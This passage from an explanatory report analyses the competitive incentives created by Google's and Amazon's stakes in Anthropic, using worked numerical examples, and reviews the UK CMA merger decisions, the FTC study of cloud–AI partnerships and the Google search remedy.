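Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic is publicly known, but the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of lost Gemini sales go to Claude, and $100 of sales of either model costs $40 to run, leaving a profit of $60. Google then recovers 0.134 × 0.30 × $60, or $2.41, for each $100 sale it loses. If it owned all of Anthropic, it would recover $18.

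The $2.41 works like an extra cost of keeping a Gemini customer. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a company passes half of such a cost on to customers. Before counting any change in Claude's price, Google would therefore charge about $1.20 more for $100 of Gemini, compared with $9 more if it owned Anthropic outright.

If Google controlled Anthropic, it would also set the price of Claude. Suppose 20% of lost Claude sales go to Gemini. Each lost Claude sale would then earn Google an average of $12 in Gemini profit, minus Google's share of the $60 that Anthropic loses.

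| Google's position | Recovered per lost Gemini sale | Net effect on Google of a lost Claude sale | Who sets Claude's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | $0 | gains $12.00 | Anthropic |
| Silent 13.4% stake | $2.41 | gains $3.96 | Anthropic |
| Controlling 13.4% stake | $2.41 | gains $3.96 | Google |
| Full ownership | $18.00 | loses $48.00 | Google |

A controlling minority stake would harm Claude's customers most. Google would gain from every customer Claude lost until Claude's price reached about $130, so it would raise the price at least that far. A full owner would raise it less because it would bear the whole loss. For this reason, Salop and O'Brien found that control combined with a small financial interest can harm competition more than a complete merger. In practice, the danger is limited because courts can hold a controlling shareholder liable for damaging a company in this way.

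Google's business with Anthropic may affect Google's incentives more than its shares do. If the customer who leaves Gemini buys Claude directly from Anthropic, Google's share of the profit is $8.04. If the customer buys Claude through Google's Vertex AI and Google keeps a $16 fee, based on the average rate for 2025, Google gets the fee plus $5.90 through its stake. If Google sold all its shares, it would lose the $5.90 but still collect the fee.

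For Amazon, the relevant share is closer to 23.6% than to 14.6%, because its unconverted notes also gain value when Anthropic does. With the same invented values, Amazon would recover $4.25 per lost sale. The ownership cap delays the conversion but does little to reduce this incentive.

The stake also slightly reduces Google's return on improving Gemini's quality. If a better version of Gemini took customers from Claude, Google would lose its share of the profit Anthropic would have made from them.

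### The motive to supply or withhold chips

A share of Anthropic's profits gives Google a reason to keep supplying it with chips, because Google would lose money as a shareholder if it withheld them. But Gemini might win some of the customers that Claude could no longer serve, which would offset some of that loss.

Suppose Google earns $30 from renting a block of TPUs to Anthropic, and Anthropic earns $100 from using it (both figures are invented). If Google left the block idle, it would lose the $30 and also $13.40, its share of Anthropic's $100. Withholding the block would be profitable only if it raised Gemini's profit by more than $43.40. Without the stake, the threshold would be $30, and with full ownership it would be $130.

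In a shortage, another customer would rent the block, so Google could withhold it from Anthropic without losing the $30. Withholding it would then be profitable if Gemini gained more than $13.40, or if Gemini gained anything at all had Google no stake. The stake therefore protects Anthropic most when chips are scarce, although a modest gain for Gemini could still make withholding worthwhile.

Amazon probably has less to gain through its own models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* describes a market dominated by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, not Amazon. But Amazon also owns part of OpenAI, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler estimates at about 6%. On that estimate, an extra $100 of profit would be worth $6 to Amazon if OpenAI earned it and $23.60 if Anthropic did, counting the notes. Based on ownership alone, Amazon would favour OpenAI only if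 OpenAI could earn almost four times as much as Anthropic from the same chips.

Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, raises the same concern about Nvidia, which has invested in several AI developers that need its chips. Nvidia could favor those developers over their competitors, though Jing knows of no public evidence that it has. Jing also argues that SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, might compete less hard with Anthropic because it earns so much from renting computers to Anthropic, an effect that doesn't depend on ownership.

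*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) is a mathematical model of companies that sell AI models to application developers and also compete with them. The model has only one supplier, but the paper notes that a supplier has less motive to withhold supply when customers can switch easily. The same logic should apply to chips. If Google withheld TPUs and Anthropic moved the work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google would lose the rental income and Gemini would gain little.

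So far, Google has helped Anthropic get more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* reports that Anthropic has arranged financing for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, to be installed in five data centres run by Fluidstack. Lenders provided about $15.2 billion for the buildings, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Google would be unlikely to take on that risk if it wanted to keep Anthropic short of computing power. The guarantee gives Google another reason to want the project to succeed.

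*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that cloud companies gain from such deals both as shareholders and as suppliers. Both gains give Amazon and Google a reason to supply Anthropic. For Google, this holds at least while the gains exceed Gemini's losses to Claude.

### Two rivals with stakes in the same company

Amazon and Google compete with each other as well as with Anthropic. Their stakes don't directly reduce competition between the two, because Google recovers none of the lost profit when a Gemini customer switches to Amazon's Nova. But both companies gain when a customer chooses Claude, whichever of them loses the sale.

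In the example above, a Gemini customer who buys Claude directly from Anthropic brings Google $8.04 through its stake and Amazon $8.76, excluding Amazon's notes. Google has no reason to consider Amazon's gain when it sets Gemini's price alone. If the two companies set their prices together, they would count the full $16.80. Their stakes therefore give them a shared interest in higher prices about twice as strong as Google's own.

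An agreement to raise prices would be illegal, but companies can sometimes keep prices high without one if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. In economic theory, the stakes could make this easier or harder. Google has less reason to cut prices if doing so would take customers from Claude and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. But the shares also make retaliation more expensive for Google, so its rivals have less reason to fear it.

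Anthropic is probably safer from a chip shortage with two large suppliers among its owners than it would be with one. If Google withheld capacity, Amazon would have a reason to provide it, because Amazon would earn rent on the chips and protect its stake.

### Where the reasoning could fail

The pricing argument assumes that Gemini and Claude are substitutes. Brookings supports this, describing the leading models as close to commodities, which buyers treat as interchangeable. But if the models were fully interchangeable, competition would make it hard for Anthropic to earn $60 on a $100 sale. The effect is large only if many customers switch to Claude and Anthropic makes a good profit on them, but profits tend to be lower when customers switch easily.

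Evidence on how customers switch comes mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use many companies' models through one connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models mainly took users from competitors while others mainly attracted new users, and that many applications used several models at once. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that no single model was best for every use and that most firms concentrated on one model. The fraction of lost Gemini sales that go to Claude therefore probably varies a lot by task.

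Customers could also leave for cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can run. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that other developers can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, which keeps prices down. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily, so that share may not reflect large companies' choices. If only 10% of lost Gemini sales went to Claude, Google would recover 80 cents per lost sale instead of $2.41.

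Google's managers must also care about the value of its stake. They can hardly overlook it, because nearly half of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its shares in private companies, as ProMarket reports. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of the year, mostly from its Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg.

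A manager who sets Gemini's prices, however, probably has targets for Gemini's sales and no responsibility for Google's investments. One customer's choice has no visible effect on Anthropic's share price. Senior executives are more likely to decide how to divide scarce chips among large customers than to set model prices, and a serious chip shortage at Anthropic could change its share price. The stakes may therefore affect chip supply more than model prices.

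The silent-interest model assumes that Amazon and Google have no hidden influence over Anthropic. Hunold and Schluetter model what happens when an investor does have influence, through formal rights or informally. The target then takes the investor's profits into account, as if it owned part of the investor. If Anthropic's managers valued each dollar of Google's profit at 10 cents, they would count an average of $1.20 as recovered whenever Claude lost a $100 sale, using the example's 20% and $60. They would also bargain less hard over the price of TPUs, because they would count part of any overpayment as a gain.

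It is hard to establish how much influence a given stake brings. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) calls knowledge of how ownership translates into control "unsettled". The paper is about investors that own shares in several competing companies, and it criticises the empirical studies that started the debate about them for having only a loose connection to economic theory.

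Some evidence suggests that start-ups change after a large company invests in them. The OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) compared start-ups that had corporate investors with similar ones funded by traditional venture capital. Those with corporate investors later filed fewer patents, especially when the investor came from a highly digital industry, though the impact of their inventions increased. Earlier studies had found more patenting after such investments. Fewer patents could reflect the investor's influence or a change in what the start-up chose to patent. Patents are also a poor measure of an AI developer's work.

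### Research on cloud companies' investments

Recent research on cloud companies' stakes in AI developers mostly counts deals. *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments* (Kim and Widder, 2025) uses the investment database Crunchbase to study Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Each was the only investor in 53% to 57% of its deals, compared with an average of 34% for other large technology companies. Kim and Widder call this a "soft" form of vertical integration, in which a company gains influence over its customers or suppliers without buying them.

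*Funding the AI Cloud*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used another database, PitchBook, to count investments in AI companies between 2011 and 2024. Alphabet made nearly 1,100, Microsoft 511 and Amazon 220. Since 2023, half of Microsoft's and Amazon's investments have gone to AI companies.

These counts give a tiny start-up the same weight as Anthropic. More than half of Google's investments in Kim and Widder's data came through accelerators, programmes that give very young companies money, advice and computing credits. A start-up whose only investor is its cloud provider is in a much weaker position than Anthropic, which has many investors and several suppliers.

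Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) describe a different harm to competition in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. They argue that large companies and their AI partners can charge too little for AI services because their accounts understate how quickly computing equipment needs replacing. Low prices attract business customers, who then find it expensive to leave. On this view, the practice would mainly hurt companies that build applications, and competition between Claude and Gemini could stay strong.

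Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Role of Digital Platforms in Shaping Tech Venture Innovation*, reviewed the wider literature on large technology platforms and start-ups. They found benefits and possible inefficiencies, and identified questions that researchers need to answer before they can properly evaluate policy proposals.

None of this work estimates how the Anthropic stakes have changed the price of Gemini or the supply of chips. A price effect would be very hard to detect because it is about 1% in the worked example, while Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Records of who received scarce chips, and when, would allow a better test, but Amazon and Google don't publish them.

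## Material influence and the two UK decisions

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether Amazon and Google had material influence over Anthropic. It found that Google did not, but it never decided whether Amazon did.

### When an investment counts as a merger

UK merger law covers some investments that are far smaller than a takeover. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review an investment only if it passes three tests:

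- Control: the investor and the company must "cease to be distinct", which means coming under common ownership or control.
- Size: the company's UK sales, or a share of the supply of some product in the UK, must be above a set level.
- Time: the CMA must start an in-depth investigation within four months of the deal. If the companies kept the deal quiet, the four months begin when it becomes public or the CMA hears of it.

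Passing these tests only gives the CMA jurisdiction. It must then assess whether the deal could substantially reduce competition. The initial investigation, Phase 1, normally takes up to 40 working days, and a deal that raises serious concerns goes to a longer Phase 2. Companies don't have to notify the CMA of a deal, so its staff look for deals that may need investigating. They picked out both Anthropic partnerships.

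### The three levels of control

| Level | What the investor can do | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's commercial policy | Over 25% of the votes, board seats, or contracts that make the company dependent |
| De facto control | Determine that policy without a majority of the votes | Over half of the votes that shareholders actually cast |
| Controlling interest | Outvote all other shareholders | Over 50% of the voting rights |

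Commercial policy includes a company's budget, business plans, senior appointments and major investments. An investor can have material influence without taking part in daily management. The CMA's current guidance, from December 2025, adds that the ability to use this influence is enough, so the CMA does not have to show that the investor has ever used it.

Votes are the most familiar route to material influence. In a UK company, a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can usually block special resolutions, which many important decisions require. A smaller shareholder can sometimes do the same if few others vote. Board seats are another route, because directors vote on the company's plans.

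Contracts can also give influence over a company. A lender might threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company drops a plan, or a supplier might threaten to cut off something the company can't easily buy elsewhere. Other shareholders may follow an investor's advice because of its expertise. The CMA also considers whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor, even if the investor makes no demand.

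Dependence on a supplier does not by itself give the supplier material influence. A mill that supplies all of a bakery's flour has material influence over the bakery only if it can use that dependence to affect decisions such as the bakery's choice of products or customers.

Keeping a stake below 15%, as Google's 14.99% cap does, gives an investor only limited protection. The CMA may examine any shareholding, and it can find material influence below 15% in "certain limited circumstances". The law firm Clifford Chance complained that the CMA had not specified those circumstances in a 2025 draft of its guidance. The final version requires "significant other factors", such as board seats or contracts that create dependence, and the CMA says it has rarely found influence below 15%. The percentages matter mainly as a measure of voting power, and Google's shares carry no votes.

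### Amazon's case ended on size

When the CMA decided Amazon's case on 27 September 2024, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, all of it in two convertible notes that had not yet converted into shares.

The CMA found that the partnership failed the size test because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was below the £70 million then required. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, or about £32 million.

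A deal could also meet the size test if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some kind of product or service in the UK. The CMA tried several descriptions of what Amazon and Anthropic both sold and several ways of measuring their shares, and it collected information from other companies. It found no description under which their combined share reached 25%.

Because the deal did not meet the size test, the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It noted Amazon's consistent denials without endorsing them. It also wrote that agreements like Amazon's, including those on computing, distribution and consultation, could in principle contribute to material influence.

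During the inquiry, Amazon told CIO Dive that its work with Anthropic did not raise competition concerns or "meet the CMA's own threshold for review". The CMA agreed that the threshold was not met, and it did not assess whether the partnership raised competition concerns. Its decision therefore neither cleared Amazon of influence over Anthropic nor approved the partnership.

### The critics' case against Amazon

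Article 19 had urged the CMA to go much further, with the support of Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute and other civil society groups. Its submission, *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), covered Amazon's deal with Anthropic and two deals by Microsoft, but not Google's stake, which the CMA had not yet begun to investigate.

The coalition argued that Amazon appeared to have material influence over Anthropic, and gave four reasons. Anthropic relied on AWS for its most important work, including the development of future models. It apparently had to use Amazon's chips. It had to give AWS customers early access to some features of its models and let Amazon's engineers build Claude into their work. Amazon had also invested $4 billion in the company.

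Article 19's coalition also predicted that these terms could make the partnership exclusive in practice, even if the contracts allowed Anthropic to use other suppliers, because moving to another cloud would be expensive and Anthropic might never do it. The coalition expected Amazon's money to discourage Anthropic from developing products that competed with Amazon's.

The prediction of exclusivity was wrong, since Anthropic now buys from several large suppliers. The argument about dependence is stronger, because AWS is still Anthropic's primary cloud provider and would be hard to replace. But to show material influence, the coalition would have needed evidence that Amazon could use this dependence to shape Anthropic's strategy, and it had only public announcements.

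The coalition also asked the CMA to consider Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The CMA could use that law against a harmful term in a supply contract without showing that Amazon had any control over Anthropic. Neither Anthropic decision addressed this possibility, because both concerned only merger law.

### Why the CMA found that Google had no material influence

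The CMA decided Google's case on 19 November 2024. Anthropic's UK turnover was again too low to meet the turnover test, but the share-of-supply test was harder to dismiss because Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading models. The CMA left the share-of-supply test undecided, which is probably why it had to examine Google's influence in full after avoiding the question for Amazon.

The CMA started with Google's rights as a shareholder. Google had no voting rights or board seats, and any notes it converted would also become nonvoting shares. To Anthropic's knowledge, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked for Google.

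The CMA then considered whether Google's right to consult Anthropic's management made up for its lack of votes. It thought this unlikely, partly because the other investors with such rights might want different things. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

The point about other investors is weaker than the evidence of how Anthropic behaved, because Anthropic's managers might listen more closely to an investor that also supplies their chips than to a venture capital fund with an identical right. The CMA accepted that the other investors' rights were not conclusive.

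Google's AI expertise could have given its advice extra weight, but Amazon and other investors also had considerable expertise. The internal documents did not suggest that Google was trying to shape Anthropic's policy or that Anthropic gave Google's views special weight.

The CMA found that Anthropic had avoided depending on one company for computing, distribution or funding. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, customers could buy Claude through Bedrock or directly, and Anthropic kept raising money from a range of investors.

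This reasoning supports Google's case more than Amazon's. Anthropic could do without Google partly because it bought so much from Amazon, which is little evidence that it could also do without Amazon. The CMA never had to examine whether it could.

The CMA also reviewed many of the two companies' internal documents. The documents showed frequent contact, but most of it was technical and concerned carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. The published text omits the sentence directly after this finding and an entire item from the discussion of Google's rights.

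In Phase 1, the CMA can take a case further if a merger "is or may be" present. To end Google's case, it had to conclude that there was no realistic prospect that a merger existed. Its finding on Google's influence was therefore stronger than a conclusion that influence had not been proved.

The decision still covered only the partnership "in its current form", and the CMA did not assess the effect on competition. Verdict and other outlets reported that the CMA had "cleared" the partnership. The word is more accurate for the Google decision than for the Amazon one, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the CMA had found the partnership harmless.

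### How Microsoft's influence over OpenAI compares

In March 2025 the CMA did find material influence in a similar case. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment in 2019. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director by then, and most of its veto rights were the kind investors use to protect their money.

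Microsoft's influence came from other parts of its relationship with OpenAI. It had invested over $13 billion and was the company's largest investor. Until January 2025 it was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. Its executives had regular contact with OpenAI's senior management.

The CMA had opened the case to find out whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and reinstated him days later after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. OpenAI had also raised money from new investors and made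 a deal with Apple, so Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy.

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Material influence | Not decided | No | Yes, since 2019 |
| UK turnover high enough | No | No | Not decided |
| Share of supply high enough | No | Not decided | Not decided |
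| Harm to competition | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Amazon and Google have weaker contractual positions than Microsoft. Anthropic buys computing from several companies, and the licences the CMA described in 2024 were not exclusive. On the public evidence, neither investor has as much influence over Anthropic as Microsoft had over OpenAI.

The CMA could not have judged Microsoft's influence over OpenAI from public evidence. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. It later described ways Microsoft could put pressure on it, and internal documents supported this. For example, Microsoft's control over computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Amazon denies having influence over Anthropic, and no published finding of this kind has tested that denial.

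### The evidence for influence in late 2026

| Possible source of influence | In the 2024 decisions | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | None for Google's shares; Amazon held notes | No general vote for either |
| Board seats | None for Google; no finding for Amazon | None disclosed |
| Consultation rights | Both companies | Not known whether they survived the listing |
| Computing | Amazon was the primary provider and Google a major one | 12% of Anthropic's commitments are to Amazon and 13% to Google |
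| Distribution | Both sold Claude | 44% of revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Funding | Anthropic relied on private investors | Anthropic has access to public markets and a large cash reserve |

The argument that Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic through funding is weaker than it was in 2024, because Anthropic no longer depends on the money they have yet to provide.

Computing is harder to judge. The CMA would ask whether Anthropic has to buy a large proportion of its computing from one supplier and whether it could readily replace that supplier. The 12% and 13% in the table don't measure Anthropic's current dependence because they cover spending over many years. If Amazon provides most of the chips Anthropic uses today, it could have more influence now than its share of future spending suggests.

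Distribution is similarly hard to assess, because the share of Anthropic's revenue that goes through each cloud is not public. A cloud that handled 30% of Anthropic's sales would have a stronger position than one that handled 5%.

The finding that Google's shares carry no general vote is still correct and needs little new investigation. The rest of the Google decision relied on documents from 2024 or earlier, which predate nearly all of the money and most of the computing commitments. A new review would need newer documents, the current consultation rights, and figures for how much computing and revenue Anthropic gets through Google. For Amazon, the CMA would have to start from the beginning because it made no finding to update.

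### Whether the deals are now large enough

The size test is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Parliament raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, but Anthropic's sales have grown far more. According to the CMA's *Mergers guidance on jurisdiction and procedure* (2025), the new thresholds apply to deals completed since 1 January 2025, including all of Amazon's and Google's 2026 investments.

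Anthropic's UK turnover is not public. For a deal completed in 2026, the CMA would normally use turnover from 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. Anthropic would have reached the £100 million threshold if UK customers provided just under 3% of that revenue. The UK's share of the world economy is about the same, so Anthropic may well have passed the threshold.

For a deal completed in 2027, the CMA would normally use the figures for 2026. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year, and its UK sales almost certainly exceeded £100 million, which is about 0.4% of that amount.

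The share-of-supply test may also be easier to meet. In August 2026, *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests* (Hunt, 2026) reported data suggesting that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in UK subscriptions. Subscriptions are only one part of the supply of AI models, but the CMA has wide discretion over which products to count. It can use any reasonable description of them that is relevant to a possible competition concern, and can measure shares by value, volume or capacity.

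If Claude had 24% of UK spending on some type of AI model and Gemini had 10%, their combined 34% would be enough to pass the test. If Claude already had 25%, even a tiny share for Amazon's Nova models would be enough, because the investor's share can be any size above zero.

A further test, introduced in 2025, applies when one company has at least 33% of the supply of some product in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a connection to the UK. Selling to UK customers is enough of a connection, so Anthropic qualifies whatever its turnover.

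Google would probably meet the other conditions through its search engine, since the CMA noted in 2024 that Google was putting AI models into search. Amazon might meet them through AWS, one of the largest cloud providers in the UK. The CMA would still need to connect the product it chose to a possible competition problem. If this test had existed in 2024, Anthropic's low turnover might not have been enough to end Amazon's case.

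### Whether the CMA still has time

The four-month limit could be a greater obstacle to a CMA review than size. Once an investor has material influence, buying more shares does not create a new merger unless it gives the investor de facto control or a controlling interest. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, the CMA is probably too late to review it.

A fast-growing company can be too small to review when an investor gains influence over it, and by the time the company becomes important, it can be too late to review that influence. This happened with Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. In 2023 it decided not to investigate Microsoft's new $10 billion investment because it thought Microsoft had probably had the same level of influence since 2019. By then OpenAI was a major company, but the CMA could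 no longer review the original deal.

When an investor gains control through a series of deals within two years, the CMA may extend its reach by treating them all as happening on the date of the last one. Google's latest purchase and the conversion of some of Amazon's notes happened at Anthropic's listing in November 2026. The two years before the share sale closed on 20 November include Amazon's second $4 billion investment, announced on 22 November 2024, and almost everything Google has done with Anthropic since the CMA's Google decision.

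On that basis, the CMA would have until about 20 March 2027 to begin an in-depth investigation. It would have to show that Amazon or Google first gained material influence during those two years. The companies could reply that converting notes or buying nonvoting shares did not change their influence, and that the important contracts dated from April 2026 or earlier. If the CMA had to count from April, the four months would have run out in August.

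A new review is therefore legally possible but open to challenge. It is more likely to succeed if the CMA finds that the influence is recent. No new inquiry into either stake had become public by early December 2026. The last entry on the CMA's case page for Google, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), is the publication of the full decision on 24 December 2024. The CMA could be making informal enquiries, which it doesn't always announce.

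The government has proposed narrowing the CMA's discretion in such cases by replacing the open-ended tests for material influence and share of supply with closed lists of criteria, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie, *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). The consultation ran until 31 March 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, which also reports that CMA interventions had already fallen sharply in the previous year.

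A closed list would help investors predict whether the CMA could review a deal, but it could also make unusual relationships harder to review. The CMA can currently consider all of Amazon's roles together, even if none would amount to material influence by itself.

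## US inquiries, the Google search case and reviews elsewhere

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied both of Anthropic's partnerships during 2024, while the CMA was investigating them in Britain, but the FTC never judged whether they were lawful. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stake, but it dropped the request in March 2025.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

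In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents and answer questions about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It chose these three partnerships because they appeared to be the largest of their kind.

The orders relied on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission demand information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC may publish what it learns, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It cannot use such a study to fine a company or change a contract, and would have to bring a separate case to do either.

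Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wanted to know whether the cloud companies had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their money, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). The five companies supplied information until September 2024. FTC staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

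The staff found cloud spending commitments. According to public reports, Anthropic initially committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which had invested $4 billion by then, and $3 billion with Google, which had invested about $2.55 billion. The staff's term "circular spending" fits these early deals well, because the investors' money could have paid for most of the computing Anthropic had promised to buy.

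One of the cloud companies had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but the internal documents suggested that several of the five companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among the strategic reasons for its partnership. One noted that it risked little by building computing capacity for its partner, because it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if the partner ran out of money.

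The staff's examples of board seats came from Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff also found that at least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions.

Exclusivity varied between partnerships. Some agreements instead used "parity" terms, which stop a developer from favoring other sales channels over its partner's cloud. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or draw customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there. One cloud company also wanted parity in prices, marketing and the commissions earned by the developer's sales staff.

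The CMA had described a promise by Anthropic to offer future Claude models on Amazon's cloud, but its published text gave no deadline. If the parity term came from Amazon's contract, Anthropic had to offer each model there by the day it released the model itself. But the FTC's staff did not say which partnership the term came from, and it could equally have been Google's or Microsoft's.

### What the cloud companies could see

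The documents showed that the partnerships gave cloud companies a great deal of information. At least one cloud company could see data about its partner's direct sales, including customer numbers, and reviewed revenue trends every week. A cloud company learns much less by selling a model on its own platform. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure would be needed.

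At least one cloud company could also use the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one of the companies called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

The cloud companies had different ideas about what this knowledge was for. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own models became competitive, which could add a competitor to the market. Elsewhere in the documents, executives of a cloud company agreed that it made little sense to spend heavily on their own generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. That approach could remove a competitor, and it is direct evidence that an investment can weaken a company's motive to develop rival models, though both Amazon and Google continued to develop theirs.

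To protect confidential information, the staff usually did not name the company a finding concerned. But two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so any finding about "multiple partnerships" must apply to at least one of Anthropic's.

| What the staff found | How many partnerships | Must include Amazon's or Google's? |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company shares the developer's revenue | Multiple | Yes |
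| Limits on sharing the partnership's benefits with other companies | Multiple | Yes |
| Access to some of the developer's core technology | Multiple | Yes |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one | No |
| No earlier release on the developer's own service | At least one | No |
| Data about the developer's direct sales | At least one | No |

"At least one" can also understate how widely a finding applies. The staff used that phrase for the right to consult and advise a partner's management, but the UK decisions show that both Amazon and Google had that right.

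The core technology that Anthropic shared probably did not include Claude's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Information reported during Khan's inquiry that neither Amazon nor Google had access to them, while Microsoft had the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. A company with the weights can run a copy of the model without its developer's help, which is much faster than building its own from knowledge of how the model was trained.

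The staff found that some of the developers' computing discounts were significantly larger than those the cloud companies advertised. The staff did not collect data on the private discounts that other large customers negotiated, so the finding does not show that the developers got unusually good prices for their size.

### What the FTC left undecided

The final part of the staff's report set out "areas to watch". The staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to change suppliers. They also thought the cloud companies might use sensitive information from their partners to develop competing products. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or carry out a formal legal or economic analysis.

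Two Republican commissioners objected to that part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called it speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. Holyoak joined his statement and published her own.

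Ferguson still voted to publish the report. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not control the developers who could challenge them. He criticized the report's predictions, not its description of the contracts, which came from the companies' own documents. He became the FTC's chairman three days later.

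The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the report as having no "disturbing findings". The staff found no violation, but they had not looked for one. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, by contrast, expected the new administration to examine the AI industry more closely, since both President Trump and the Republican commissioners had called for tougher enforcement against large technology companies.

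The FTC turned to Anthropic again in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the same day the company published its prospectus. The FTC can compel witnesses in this inquiry, but it reportedly concerns safety, not who owns Anthropic.

### How the Google search case reached Anthropic

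In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department's first proposed remedy, in November 2024, would have made Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

The case was relevant to Anthropic because people increasingly use AI models to answer questions they would once have typed into a search engine. If Claude could take users from Google Search, Google owned part of a potential competitor to the business it had illegally protected. Selling the stake would have removed that interest and kept Google from buying into the technology that might replace search.

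A sale would have directly affected Anthropic, although it was not accused of anything. In February 2025 it told the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. A sale could also have made fundraising harder, because investors who bought Google's shares would have paid Google and might have had less to put into Anthropic. Google's stake was worth about $8.6 billion, roughly two and a half times the $3.5 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in March 2025.

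The department dropped the proposed sale in March 2025, saying new evidence showed that banning Google from AI investments could have unintended consequences. It instead asked for advance notice of future AI investments. Data Center Dynamics noted that Google could still have to report its investments to the department.

Court papers from the dispute also revealed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seats or board observer. Siegler wrote in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* that Anthropic's own lawyers had sent *The New York Times* the unredacted version.

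The same papers showed that Google planned to lend Anthropic another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible debt. At the valuation of the time, buying that much in new shares would have raised Google's stake to just over 15%. Google may have chosen a loan because it would not count as stock until it converted, although convertible notes were already common in Anthropic's financing.

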